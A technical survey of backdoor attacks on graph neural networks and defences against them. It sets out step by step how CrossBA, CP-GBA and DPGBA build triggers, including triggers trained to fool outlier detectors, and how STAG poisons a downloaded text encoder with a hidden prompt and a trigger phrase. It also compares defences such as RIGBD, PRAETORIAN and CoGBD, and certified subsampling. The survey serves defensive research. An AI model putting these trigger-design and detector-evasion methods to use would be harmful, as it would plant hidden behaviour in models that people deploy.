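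The attacker in their method, CrossBA, controls the pre-training but knows nothing about the later task. The trigger $\Delta$ is a triangle of three new nodes, which the attacker links to a random node of a graph $G$. For each pre-training graph, the encoder $E$ learns to minimise

$$\ell_{\text{bkd}} = -\,\mathrm{sim}\big(E(G \oplus \Delta),\, E(\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(E(G \oplus \Delta),\, E(G)\big)$$

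The first term moves the triggered graph's vector closer to the vector of the trigger alone, and the second moves it away from the clean graph's vector. Other terms preserve the encoder's normal behaviour and make the trigger nodes resemble the node they attach to. The attacker alternates between training the trigger's features and training the encoder.

Lyu and colleagues pre-trained encoders on ENZYMES, a collection of 600 protein graphs, and then used them to classify papers in Cora and CiteSeer. The attack succeeded 87% to 100% of the time across three prompt methods and two types of encoder. Clean accuracy fell by at most one point. In one case it rose from 64% to 90%, so small differences in accuracy mean little here. Two versions of GCBA, adapted for an attacker who has no examples of the target class, succeeded 0% to 100% of the time and often reduced accuracy by a large amount.

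Lyu and colleagues also pre-trained encoders on pieces of an Amazon network of photography products. With these encoders, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on both node and graph classification in the two citation networks. They do not say whether they used the same encoder for both tasks, but they could have, because CrossBA uses no information about the later task.

However, the change of task was smaller than it sounds. The experiments turn each paper into a small graph of the paper and its neighbourhood, much as the first graph backdoor study did with Twitter users, so the encoder still produces one vector per graph. A classifier that uses only the target node's vector would be a harder test, because a trigger attached elsewhere in the neighbourhood might not affect that vector.

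The attacker also cannot choose the target class. CrossBA counts a success when the new classifier puts a triggered input in the same class as the trigger's vector, whichever class that is. CrossBA also has no clean-model baseline.

The trigger could also be difficult to use in practice. The experiments compress each dataset's features to 100 numbers, which describe proteins in one dataset and the words of a paper in the other. An attacker would have to write a paper whose words compress to the trigger's values, without knowing how the victim compresses them.

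Lyu and colleagues argue that prompts help the backdoor transfer. They prove an upper limit on the backdoor's loss in the new task, and this limit falls as the prompt makes the new graphs look more like the pre-training graphs. But lowering this limit does not guarantee a lower loss, and changing the number of prompt nodes had little effect on the attack's success.

### One poisoned dataset, three ways of training

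An attacker who can only poison data may not anticipate how the victim will train the encoder. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, first circulated in October 2025, tests this problem on Pubmed. Triggers designed against an ordinary supervised GCN succeeded 88% to 93% of the time on a supervised GAT, but only 20% to 38% of the time on GraphPrompt, which is about chance with three classes.

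The paper's own attack, CP-GBA, builds triggers that an attacker can reuse.

1. The attacker trains a clean GCN, samples small subgraphs around target-class nodes and groups them by their vectors. One representative of each group goes into a pool of triggers.
2. For each node to be poisoned, the attacker picks the trigger whose nodes resemble it most, attaches it and gives the node a false label.
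3. With a frozen pre-trained encoder, the attacker trains a prompt and a classifier on the clean and poisoned nodes.
4. The attacker then adjusts the triggers so that this classifier puts other nodes in the target class, with a similarity penalty like UGBA's. Steps 3 and 4 alternate.

The victims trained node classifiers by supervised, contrastive or prompt learning. The table shows average attack success over all three, without a defence. The DPGBA attack trains its triggers to match the feature distribution of real nodes.

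| Dataset | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | CP-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 50% | 63% | 44% | 96% |
| Pubmed | 68% | 70% | 67% | 96% |
| Facebook | 41% | 65% | 48% | 94% |
| OGB-arxiv | 24% | 70% | 73% | 92% |

GTA's 68% on Pubmed overstates how well the attack works. With contrastive learning, GTA reduced clean accuracy from 84% to 20% and put every triggered node in the target class, so the model had probably stopped distinguishing between classes. The prompt-based victims were only 28% to 44% accurate even without an attack, so high success against them is weak evidence about models that someone would deploy.

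Prompt learning may also matter less than the paper's theory implies. When the researchers trained the triggers with a supervised GCN instead of GraphPrompt, attack success on Cora fell from 95% to 84%, still well above UGBA's 63%. Real subgraphs of the target class may be useful triggers however the attacker refines them. The comparison is uncertain because clean accuracy in the same test was 33% with GraphPrompt and 82% with the GCN, so the victim models may also have differed.

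CP-GBA works across training methods, but the task is always node classification. The paper lists attacks that work across node-level and graph-level tasks as future work, although its introduction credits CrossBA with working across tasks.

### Backdoors in graph foundation models

A graph foundation model is pre-trained for use on many datasets and tasks. *Trojaning the Alignment* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) attacks a type in which every node has a text, such as a paper's abstract. Training makes the graph encoder's vector for a node's neighbourhood resemble a language model's vector for the node's text. The model can then label a node by comparing the node's vector with descriptions of the classes, or by passing the vector to a language model.

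The STAG attack assumes an attacker who can add nodes and text to a public graph and who also supplies the text encoder that the victim downloads. The victim trains the graph encoder privately and assigns the labels.

1. A generator designs a subgraph for each poisoned node and trains it against a surrogate encoder, so that the node's graph vector moves towards the average text vector of the target class.
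2. A language model writes five descriptions in the style of the target class. The attacker gives the trigger nodes the one closest to the features the generator wanted.
3. The attacker adds a fixed phrase to each poisoned node's text. A hidden prompt in the text encoder moves texts with this phrase towards the triggered graph vectors, while keeping other texts close to their own graphs.
4. The victim trains on the graph with this text encoder and learns the association.
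5. At test time, the attacker attaches a trigger subgraph to the target node and adds the phrase to its text.

In this kind of training, the text vector largely serves as a label. Controlling the text encoder therefore lets the attacker do something close to relabeling nodes without changing any labels.

The table shows averages over three foundation models: GraphCLIP, GraphGPT and G2P2. All the tests are node classification.

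| Dataset | Success, CrossBA | Success, STAG | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, STAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 33.7% | 97.0% | 74.1% | 74.2% |
| CiteSeer | 41.5% | 95.9% | 71.2% | 69.7% |
| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | 58.1% | 100% | 63.6% | 63.2% |
| OGB-arxiv | 35.3% | 97.4% | 32.1% | 30.4% |

CrossBA did much worse here than in its own experiments, because the clean text pulls the graph vector back. On Cora with GraphCLIP, Lin and colleagues measured how often a triggered node's vector was closer to the target class's text than to its true class's text. This happened for 6% of nodes with only the graph trigger, 5% with only the text trigger and 97% with both. They give no clean-model baseline, but the 6% suggests that neighbours with target-class descriptions are not enough by themselves.

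The default attack is conspicuous. It poisons 40% of nodes, adding eight trigger nodes for each. If that means 40% of the training nodes, the attacker adds about 5,200 nodes to Cora, which has 2,708 papers. All eight nodes in a trigger also have the same text. Lin and colleagues also report high success at a poisoning rate of 10%, but that would still add about 1,300 nodes.

They warn that one compromised component could affect many later uses, including fraud screening and recommendation. Their experiments do not test this, because the victim trains and tests on the same network and only classifies nodes.

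### Which transfers researchers have measured

| Source of the backdoor | Later use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive encoder | New node classifier | Measured with GCBA |
| Encoder pre-trained on protein graphs | Node classification, with each node as a small graph | Measured with CrossBA |
| Encoder pre-trained on pieces of a product network | Node and graph classification | Measured with CrossBA, possibly with separate encoders |
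| Poisoned node labels | Node classifiers trained in three ways | Measured with CP-GBA |
| Poisoned graph and text encoder | Node classification | Measured with STAG |
| Poisoned graph and text encoder | Other tasks | Assumed |
| Backdoored node classifier | Graph classification | Not tested in these studies |
| Any backdoored encoder | Link prediction, edge classification or structural roles | Not tested in these studies |

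Link prediction would be the easiest untested task to add. Lyu and colleagues already pre-trained GraphPrompt's encoders by predicting links, but they tested only whether the trigger changed the labels of nodes and graphs. Attaching the trigger to pairs of unlinked nodes and scoring those pairs with the same encoders would show whether the backdoor also causes false link predictions. As with other attacks on link prediction, the test would need a clean encoder for comparison.

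## Which defences have been tested for node classification?

Dai and colleagues designed UGBA to evade a defence they introduced in the same paper. A year later, another paper introduced both a defence against UGBA and an attack that evades that new defence. Published defences for node classifiers have mostly developed in this way, with each designed to detect some trace of the latest triggers.

The defences described here all assume that the defender has the training graph, with its features and labels, and suspects that someone may have poisoned it. The defender doesn't know which nodes are poisoned, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target, and has no separate set of clean nodes. Unless stated otherwise, the attacks below attach triggers of up to three nodes and use false labels.

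### Pruning links between dissimilar nodes

The simplest defence, Prune, relies on homophily, which GTA's triggers often violate. The defender calculates the cosine similarity between the features of every two linked nodes, deletes the links with the lowest scores and trains on the remaining graph. Deleting the link between a trigger and its host disconnects the trigger, but the host keeps its false label. A stricter version, Prune+LD ("label discarding"), therefore also discards the labels of both nodes on each deleted link.

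Dai and colleagues tested both versions on OGB-arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes, deleting 10% of links. The table shows attack success rates, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

| Attack | No defence | Prune | Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random links, copied features | 61.0% (65.1%) | 8.9% (64.0%) | 3.2% (64.0%) |
| Random links, generated features | 70.8% (65.2%) | 31.2% (64.0%) | 15.3% (63.8%) |
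| GTA | 94.8% (65.6%) | 1.4% (64.5%) | 0.04% (64.1%) |
| None | (65.5%) | (62.2%) | (62.6%) |

Pruning almost eliminates GTA and lowers accuracy by about one point. On the clean graph, however, it lowers accuracy by about three points, so a defender who prunes without knowing whether the graph is poisoned risks that larger loss.

UGBA's similarity penalty protects most of its trigger links from pruning. The next table shows averages over three victim models for the smaller budgets of 10 to 160 poisoned nodes.

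| Dataset | GTA, no defence | GTA, Prune+LD | UGBA, no defence | UGBA, Prune | UGBA, Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.3% (82.9%) | 18.4% (80.2%) | 97.0% (83.9%) | 98.9% (82.7%) | 95.3% (79.9%) |
| Pubmed | 86.6% (85.1%) | 22.0% (83.8%) | 92.3% (85.1%) | 92.9% (85.1%) | 93.1% (83.8%) |
| Flickr | 88.6% (45.7%) | 0% (45.0%) | 97.4% (46.1%) | 90.3% (43.0%) | 96.8% (42.1%) |
| OGB-arxiv | 75.0% (65.5%) | 0.03% (64.3%) | 96.6% (64.1%) | 93.1% (62.6%) | 91.0% (63.2%) |

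GTA's remaining success on Cora and Pubmed is probably not due to the backdoor. With the same defence, random triggers had success rates of 16% to 17% on Cora and 22% on Pubmed, so the model seems to assign about that share of nodes to the target class anyway.

### Outlier detection, and triggers that pass it

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of feature vectors. The vectors (1, 1) and (10, 10) have a similarity of 1, but the longer one counts ten times as much when a GNN adds up the features of a node's neighbours. A generator that only has to meet a similarity threshold can therefore strengthen its triggers by making their features very large. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang and Dai, 2024) found that the triggers of both GTA and UGBA lie far from the clean nodes of Pubmed.

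Their defence uses DOMINANT, an existing outlier detector. DOMINANT is an autoencoder, a network that here compresses each node's features and links and then tries to reconstruct them. It learns to reconstruct common kinds of node well and makes larger errors on unusual ones. The defender trains it on the poisoned graph, removes the 3% of nodes with the largest errors and trains the classifier on the rest. At test time, the defender applies the same detector and threshold to new nodes and their triggers.

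This reduced the success rate of GTA and UGBA to zero on all four datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. A rate of zero is surprising, since even a clean model would put some nodes in the target class by mistake. The test may have counted any node that the detector removed as a failed attack.

Zhang and Dai then built an attack, DPGBA, whose triggers look like ordinary nodes to such a detector.

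1. The attacker trains an autoencoder on the clean graph and selects typical nodes, for example those whose reconstruction error is within one standard deviation of the average.
2. A generator designs a trigger from the host's features, as in UGBA. A second network, the detector $f_d$, learns to tell the typical nodes $V_s$ from the set of triggers $T$, while the generator learns to fool it:

$$\min_{\text{generator}}\ \max_{f_d}\ \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{g \in T} \log\big(1 - f_d(g)\big)$$

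3. Ordinary-looking triggers are harder for a victim model to learn. The attacker therefore also trains the generator to give all triggered nodes similar vectors, close to those of the target class, and puts more weight on hosts that resist the attack.
4. The attacker alternates between training these two networks and a surrogate GCN.

If the first step were not restricted to typical nodes, the generator could evade the detector by imitating the natural outliers that every dataset contains.

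| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | UGBA, no defence | UGBA, outlier detection | DPGBA, no defence | DPGBA, outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 95.1% (83.5%) | 0% (83.6%) | 96.7% (83.6%) | 93.9% (83.5%) |
| Pubmed | 40 | 92.5% (85.2%) | 0% (85.0%) | 92.6% (85.1%) | 91.8% (85.1%) |
| Flickr | 160 | 94.9% (45.4%) | 0% (45.4%) | 96.4% (45.9%) | 94.8% (45.8%) |

A fixed quota of 3% can also fail against a larger attack, even when the triggers are conspicuous. If the attacker poisons 40 nodes on Cora instead of 10, the training graph contains 120 trigger nodes, but the defender removes only about 69 nodes.

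### Dropping links at random

Prune and outlier detection both inspect the trigger's features, which the attacker can disguise. In *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead look at how the trigger affects predictions. A backdoored model has to classify the host normally when the trigger is absent, so removing the trigger's link should move the host's prediction from the target class back towards its true class. Removing an ordinary link changes the prediction less, because other neighbours usually support the same answer.

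The defender could test links one at a time, but this is slow in dense graphs and fails if the trigger has two links to its host, because the other link remains. The defence, RIGBD, drops many links at once:

1. The defender trains a GCN on the poisoned graph. Its layers use only a node's neighbours and leave out the node's own features.
2. The defender makes $K = 20$ copies of the graph, dropping each link with probability $\beta = 0.5$, and compares the prediction $p_i^k$ for node $i$ in each copy with the original prediction $p_i$:

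$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i,\, p_i^{k}\big)$$

3. The defender ranks the labelled nodes by $s$ and takes the label of the highest-ranked node as the target class. The search goes down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and the nodes above that point become suspects.
4. The defender trains a new model that learns the other labels as usual but gives the suspects a low probability of belonging to the target class.

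KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. With these settings, a trigger with one link loses it in about 10 of the 20 copies, and a trigger with two links loses both in about five.

A clean node with few links can produce the same signal. Suppose a node has two neighbours from different classes. In half of the copies only one of them remains, and the prediction may swing from one class to the other depending on which it is. The node's own features can't steady the prediction, because the GCN leaves them out. A node with 20 neighbours usually keeps about ten, so the average changes little. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this:

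$$\mathbb{P}\big(\lVert h_i^k - \mathbb{E}[h_i]\rVert_2 \ge t\big) \le 2M\exp\left(-\frac{d_i^k\,t^2}{2\rho^2B^2M}\right)$$

Here $h_i^k$ is the vector of a clean node in copy $k$, $d_i^k$ is the number of links the node has left, $M$ is the number of features, $B$ is their largest size and $\rho$ depends on the model's weights. The probability of a large deviation falls exponentially as the number of remaining links grows.

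The ranking rule makes such false alarms harmful. If a clean node ranks first, RIGBD may choose the wrong target class. Two clean nodes with other labels near the top of the ranking would end the search before it reached most of the poisoned nodes. Both mistakes seem more likely when the attacker poisons only a few nodes.

In the original tests on six datasets, with 40 to 565 poisoned nodes, RIGBD reduced the success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to at most 0.34%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points. On OGB-arxiv, DPGBA's success rate fell from 95.6% to zero, while accuracy fell from 65.7% to 65.2%.

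The final training step accounts for much of RIGBD's effectiveness. With only two copies and a drop rate of 0.1, RIGBD found 17% of the poisoned nodes, but the DPGBA attack succeeded only 1.9% of the time. When the researchers instead deleted the triggers they had found and trained normally, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time.

Deleting all the poisoned training data would not fully stop the attack on a small graph. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that DPGBA succeeded 34.7% of the time on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv on a clean model. With poisoning and no defence, it succeeded 97.7% and 95.6% of the time. Poisoning therefore accounts for about 63 percentage points on Cora and 90 on OGB-arxiv, and cleaning the training data would not remove the other 35 points on Cora.

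RIGBD got below that baseline, with 0.01% on Cora, so the trigger probably makes the repaired model less likely to predict the target class. An attacker might be able to exploit this by attaching the trigger to a node that belongs to the target class, such as an honest account, so that the model misclassifies it. Neither the attack success rate nor clean accuracy would reveal the problem.

### The same test with different results

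Later papers repeated some of these tests with the same attacks, datasets, trigger size and number of poisoned nodes. The table shows attack success after the defence, with 160 poisoned nodes on Flickr and 565 on OGB-arxiv.

| Defence, attack and dataset | Zhang, Lin and colleagues | Pan and Chen | *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGBD, GTA, Flickr | 0% | 0% | 44.7% |
| RIGBD, GTA, OGB-arxiv | 0.01% | 0% | 94.6% |
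| RIGBD, UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| RIGBD, DPGBA, Flickr | 0% | 9.8% | 85.7% |
| RIGBD, DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0% | 0.02% | 61.5% |
| Prune, DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 90.5% | 0.2% | 90.9% |

Differences this large must come from choices outside the matched settings, such as how the researchers tuned each attack and defence. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, for instance, tunes the attacks to be strong before applying any defence. Each of the three papers also proposes its own defence, which does best or nearly best in that paper's tests. Comparisons within one paper are therefore safer than comparisons between papers, but they still depend on how carefully the researchers set up the competing methods.

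### Many models that rely on different neighbours

Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, use a mixture of experts, a model made of many smaller networks (the experts) and a router that chooses a few of them for each input. A trigger affects only some of a host's neighbours, so an expert that relies on the unaffected neighbours may still classify the host correctly. In an ordinary mixture of 48 GNNs trained on a poisoned OGB-arxiv graph, UGBA succeeded less than 20% of the time against about a fifth of the experts, but the router sent fewer than 20% of the nodes to those experts.

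Their defence, RGMoE, increases the number of resistant experts and teaches the router to use them.

1. For each expert, the defender estimates how much each neighbour contributes to a node's vector. A penalty discourages any two experts from relying on the same neighbours.
2. After this training, the defender looks for nodes on which the experts disagree unusually strongly, by more than one standard deviation above the average.
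3. The defender retrains the router on these nodes with softer labels, which average the predictions of all experts. The defender can also reduce the probability of the originally predicted class. The router then depends less on the majority, which the trigger may have fooled.

The attacks were much larger than those in the other studies. On OGB-arxiv, the attacker poisoned 3% of nodes, about 5,000, or nine times the 565 used elsewhere. The results on that dataset were as follows.

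| Attack | No defence | Prune | Outlier detection | RIGBD | RGMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 95.8% (57.5%) | 8.6% (61.1%) | 11.3% (61.3%) | 49.8% (59.4%) | 3.2% (57.5%) |
| UGBA | 99.6% (62.5%) | 99.1% (61.6%) | 64.1% (60.5%) | 0.1% (60.7%) | 0.0% (63.4%) |
| DPGBA | 95.9% (60.8%) | 21.3% (61.5%) | 98.3% (58.6%) | 0.7% (61.1%) | 0.0% (62.1%) |

On the three smaller datasets, no attack succeeded more than 1.6% of the time against RGMoE. RIGBD did nearly as well in most of these tests, so RGMoE's clearest advantage is against GTA on OGB-arxiv. RGMoE also limits the damage from other attacks. When an attacker changed 3% of the links in OGB-arxiv to lower overall accuracy, RGMoE classified 53.6% of nodes correctly, compared with 48.8% for a plain GCN.

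The defence needs many experts. With only 12, DPGBA still succeeded more than 25% of the time on three of the datasets, and results varied widely between runs. An attacker might also weaken it by linking several trigger nodes directly to the host, so that fewer experts could avoid them all. Hosts with only one or two real neighbours would be the easiest targets, since they give the experts little other input.

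### The attacker's dilemma

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) proposes PRAETORIAN, a defence that combines two checks, and argues that evading one exposes the attacker to the other. A trigger has to influence its host to change a prediction. If a few nodes supply that influence, each must have a large effect on its neighbours, which the first check looks for. If the attacker spreads the influence over more nodes, their effects have to combine and their features tend to follow a common pattern, which the second check looks for.

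The first check hides a node's features and asks an autoencoder to reconstruct them from the surrounding nodes. Trigger nodes that share a pattern are easy to reconstruct, so PRAETORIAN treats a small error as suspicious, whereas outlier detection looks for large ones. The second check hides a node's features from a trained classifier and measures how much the predictions for its neighbours change. The two scores are

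$$S_{\text{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{L(i)}, \qquad S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \Big(\mathrm{KL}(y_j \,\Vert\, \bar y_j) + \mathrm{JS}(y_j \,\Vert\, \bar y_j)\Big)$$

where $L(i)$ is the reconstruction error, $y_j$ and $\bar y_j$ are the predictions for neighbour $j$ before and after hiding node $i$, and JS is a symmetric relative of KL. The defence then proceeds as follows.

1. The defender combines the two scores and passes them along the links, so that the host of a suspicious node also becomes suspicious.
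2. The defender ranks the labelled nodes, finds the largest gap between successive scores in the top 10%, and keeps the nodes above it.
3. If at least five of these nodes have the same label, the defender treats that label as a possible target class and searches around them for the trigger nodes.
4. The defender removes the suspected hosts and triggers from ordinary training, and trains the new model not to give them the target label.

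The table shows attack success when the defender uses only one of the checks, and when both are in place.

| Attack and dataset | Reconstruction only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 96.0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| UGBA, Pubmed | 54.4% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.2% | 99.1% | 0.05% |
| DPGBA, Pubmed | 3.7% | 88.1% | 2.2% |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.02% | 92.7% | 0% |

For the attacks tested, these results support the argument. Which check catches an attack can also depend on the dataset, since UGBA evades the influence check on OGB-arxiv but not on Pubmed.

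PRAETORIAN reduced average attack success from 85.0% to 0.55% across four datasets and four standard attacks (random triggers, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA). Clean accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 67.9% for undefended models and 69.5% for models trained on clean graphs. On unpoisoned graphs, PRAETORIAN flagged no nodes on Cora or Flickr and an average of two or three on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, and accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points.

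All of these attacks attach nodes. A trigger made only of the host's own features might be harder to find, because the influence check measures a node's effect on its neighbours, not on itself.

### Covering feature triggers

Pan and Chen tested existing defences against SPEAR, which changes a few of a node's features and no links. RIGBD failed because there is no trigger link to drop. Their own defence, CoGBD, compares each node's features with those of its neighbours, an idea they call feature-based homophily. A network reads the poisoned graph and produces two reconstructions for node $i$, one of its features $x_i$ and one of its neighbours' combined features $m_i$. The node's error is

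$$e_i = \lVert x_i - \hat x_i\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert m_i - \hat m_i\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x_i - \hat m_i\rVert^2$$

The last term is large when a node does not resemble the neighbourhood that the network expects for it. The defender flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors, cuts the links of suspected trigger nodes, and trains the classifier to be less confident in the labels of suspected hosts. The size of a node's error is meant to determine how strongly this applies, so that a false alarm does less harm. (The published formula gives the most suspicious nodes the least weight, which must be a sign error.)

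| Dataset | SPEAR, no defence | SPEAR, RIGBD | SPEAR, CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.3% (84.1%) | 62.3% (83.9%) | 0% (83.4%) |
| Pubmed | 92.8% (84.9%) | 90.0% (85.4%) | 7.3% (84.8%) |
| Flickr | 100% (44.3%) | 100% (43.5%) | 0% (43.6%) |
| OGB-arxiv | 96.6% (66.9%) | 96.6% (66.6%) | 0% (67.2%) |

Prune left the SPEAR attack's success rate above 95% on every dataset, and outlier detection left it above 72%. CoGBD kept the success rates of the GTA, UGBA and DPGBA attacks at or below 2.9%.

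The explanation for these results is less convincing than the results. Pan and Chen present a theorem that any effective backdoor attack makes poisoned nodes less similar to their neighbours, on average, than clean nodes are to theirs. On OGB-arxiv, SPEAR's poisoned nodes had an average similarity of 0.09, compared with 0.81 for clean nodes. On Flickr the averages were 0.31 and 0.32, a gap far too small to identify the poisoned nodes, but CoGBD still stopped the attack completely. Its success on Flickr must have depended mainly on other parts of the reconstruction error or on the training that follows.

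Like outlier detection, CoGBD flags too few nodes on Cora to include all the hosts in an attack that uses 40. CoGBD's final training step probably lets the model unlearn triggers that the search missed, as it does in RIGBD.

### Explanations and unlearning

Explanation methods, which attackers have used to place triggers, can also help defenders find them. *DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) searches for a small change to the graph that would flip a node's predicted label. Removing the trigger from a poisoned node is such a change. A generative model proposes candidate subgraphs by adding noise to the links and then removing it, and a penalty keeps the candidates close to the real data. The defender infers the target class from candidates that flip nodes of every other class to the same label, then deletes the subgraphs that best match a trigger.

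With 3% of the training data poisoned, DMGNN reduced the success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA from 86–96% to at most 2.5%. Clean accuracy fell by up to 3.4 percentage points. In the same tests, RIGBD reduced the attacks' success rates to 6–13% and usually reduced clean accuracy more than DMGNN did. Sui and colleagues argue that RIGBD trains the model to avoid a poisoned node's wrong label, but not to predict the correct one.

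GCleaner, from *No Matter What You Do* (2024), is for a defender who has a finished model but not its training data. It searches for a subgraph that makes the model give very different graphs nearly the same vector, as a trigger would. It then trains the model to ignore that subgraph, using a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher to preserve normal behaviour. It needs a small clean sample, and 1% of the data was enough to keep attack success below 10%. The experiments cover only whole-graph classification. A node-level version would have to find triggers that work across many kinds of neighbourhood, and the attacks on node classifiers already tailor their triggers to each host.

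### Attackers who know the defence

UGBA and DPGBA show how much less effective a defence can become when the attacker designs triggers to evade it. The main tests of RIGBD, RGMoE, CoGBD and DMGNN use existing attacks, although Zhang, Lin and colleagues checked that RIGBD still works when a trigger has two links to its host. PRAETORIAN is the only one of the node-level defences published with attacks designed to beat it.

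| Attack on PRAETORIAN | How it tries to avoid detection | Success after the defence |
|---|---|---|
| One node, true labels | No pattern among trigger nodes, and little change in the host's prediction | Up to 18.1% |
| Random disruption | Noise in larger triggers, and more poisoned nodes | Can reach 80% or more on Cora |
| White-box optimisation | Triggers trained against the defence itself | 3.0% with partial knowledge, 0% with full knowledge |
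| Asymmetric insertion | Weak triggers in training, strong ones at test time | 0% |
| Several target classes | Poisoned nodes divided among labels | 0% with DPGBA, 2.2% with UGBA |

Random disruption escapes the dilemma but requires adding many noisy nodes. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* counts this as a success for the defence because someone could notice the extra nodes, but PRAETORIAN does not stop the attack. Some of these attacks hardly reduced clean accuracy. The white-box result is hard to interpret. An attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one with partial knowledge, so the optimisation may have failed to find the best triggers.

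The one-node attack is more worrying because it is small. With 10 poisoned nodes on Cora, PRAETORIAN found only 28% of the hosts, and a version of DPGBA still succeeded 18.1% of the time, down from 53.7%. Some of those successes may not be due to a backdoor, since DPGBA's larger triggers also fooled a clean model. With 40 poisoned nodes, PRAETORIAN found about 60% of the hosts, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.4%.

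The defence may also miss very small attacks, because the repair starts only when at least five suspicious nodes share a label. An attacker who poisoned only four nodes would not start the repair unless a clean node with the same label also looked suspicious. Whether four nodes are enough to plant a backdoor would depend on the graph, and a small one such as Cora would be a good place to test this.

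GCleaner was also tested on a molecule dataset against an attacker who knew about the defence. The attacker trained the model to give triggered graphs dissimilar vectors, so that GCleaner's search for a common trigger would fail. The more strongly the attacker enforced this dissimilarity, the harder it was to combine a high success rate with normal accuracy, because the model also had to put the triggered graphs in one class.

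An attacker could train a trigger generator against CoGBD's reconstruction error, just as DPGBA trains its generator to fool an outlier detector. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA's trigger nodes already average 0.80 on CoGBD's similarity measure, close to the 0.83 for clean nodes, although UGBA was not designed to evade CoGBD.

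## Can a defence guarantee that a trigger will not change a prediction?

An attacker who knows a defence may find a way around it. A certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter a particular prediction, however the attacker designs it. Zhang and colleagues included a certified defence in the first graph backdoor study because they expected stronger attacks to break any defence without a certificate.

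A certificate can protect the test input or the training data. Let $f$ be a model trained on clean data and $f'$ the same model trained on poisoned data. For a graph $G$ and a trigger $\Delta$, the two guarantees are

$$\text{test input: } f'(G+\Delta) = f'(G) \qquad\qquad \text{training data: } f'(G+\Delta) = f(G+\Delta)$$

A guarantee for the test input ensures that the trigger does not change the prediction, even on a backdoored model, although the poisoning may already have made $f'(G)$ wrong. If the guarantee instead covers the training data, the poisoning does not change the prediction, but the attack can still succeed as often as the trigger fools the clean model.

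### Randomised subsampling of whole graphs

Zhang and colleagues protect the test input, using a method called randomised subsampling.

1. The defender lists all pairs of nodes in the test graph. A graph with $n$ nodes has $s = n(n-1)/2$ pairs.
2. The defender picks $z$ pairs at random, keeps them as they are (linked or unlinked) and deletes every other link. Features that depend on the links, such as degree, have to be recalculated.
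3. The defender makes $d$ such samples, classifies each with the GNN and takes the majority label.

By default, $z$ is 10% of the pairs and $d$ is 100. The prediction cannot change if the attacker alters at most $R$ pairs, where $R$ is the largest whole number that satisfies

$$\binom{s-R}{z} > \big(1.5 - \underline{p_l}\big)\binom{s}{z}$$

Here $\underline{p_l}$ is a lower bound on the probability that the GNN gives the winning label $l$ to a random sample. Dividing both sides by $\binom{s}{z}$ turns the left side into the probability $q$ that a sample contains none of the $R$ altered pairs. Such a sample is the same with or without the trigger. At worst, all the other samples switch to another label, which lowers the winning label's probability by $1-q$. That probability stays above one half if $\underline{p_l} - (1-q) > 0.5$, which is equivalent to the original inequality.

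A trigger that overwrites the links among $T$ nodes alters at most $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, so the certified trigger size is the largest $T$ for which $T(T-1)/2 \le R$.

A graph with 20 nodes has 190 node pairs. If each sample keeps 19 of them and $\underline{p_l}$ is 0.99, then $q$ must exceed 0.51 for the certificate to hold. The value of $q$ is 0.587 for five altered pairs, 0.527 for six and 0.472 for seven, so the certificate covers up to six altered pairs. A four-node trigger has six pairs and a five-node trigger has ten, so the largest certified trigger has four nodes.

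A larger graph does not raise this limit. When each sample keeps 10% of the pairs, $q$ is at most $0.9^R$ for $R$ altered pairs, and the certificate requires $q$ to exceed one half even if $\underline{p_l}$ is 1. Since $0.9^6$ is about 0.53 and $0.9^7$ is about 0.48, the certificate covers at most six altered pairs.

The default of 100 samples lowers the limit further, because the defender estimates $\underline{p_l}$ from them. At the 99.9% confidence level that Zhang and colleagues use, 100 unanimous samples give a bound of 0.933. The certificate then covers five node pairs, which is enough for a trigger of up to three nodes. Reaching a bound of 0.99 would take nearly 700 unanimous samples.

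Keeping fewer pairs raises the limit but leaves fewer links in each sample. At 1%, the limit is 68 pairs, or 12 nodes, which is still one node short of the default trigger on Twitter. An average Twitter graph would have only about ten links left in each sample.

### What subsampling did on Twitter

With triggers 20% as large as the average graph, subsampling lowered the attack success rate on Twitter by 0.39 and accuracy by 0.02. With triggers of 30%, it lowered the success rate by less than 0.01. (Another table in the paper gives a success rate of 0.35 with the defence, apparently for the 20% triggers. That would be a fall of 0.47 from the undefended 0.82.)

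The certificate does not explain either result. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 30% to the small certified sizes, which were below 10% of the average graph for every test graph. But the 20% triggers were also far above that limit. They change about 38 node pairs in an average graph, so only about 2% of samples contain none of the changed pairs. The defence probably worked at 20% because most samples contained only part of the trigger, and an attacker could respond by using a larger one.

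The GNN also has to learn from subsampled graphs. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on complete graphs and subsampled only at test time, clean accuracy was 0.48 and the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

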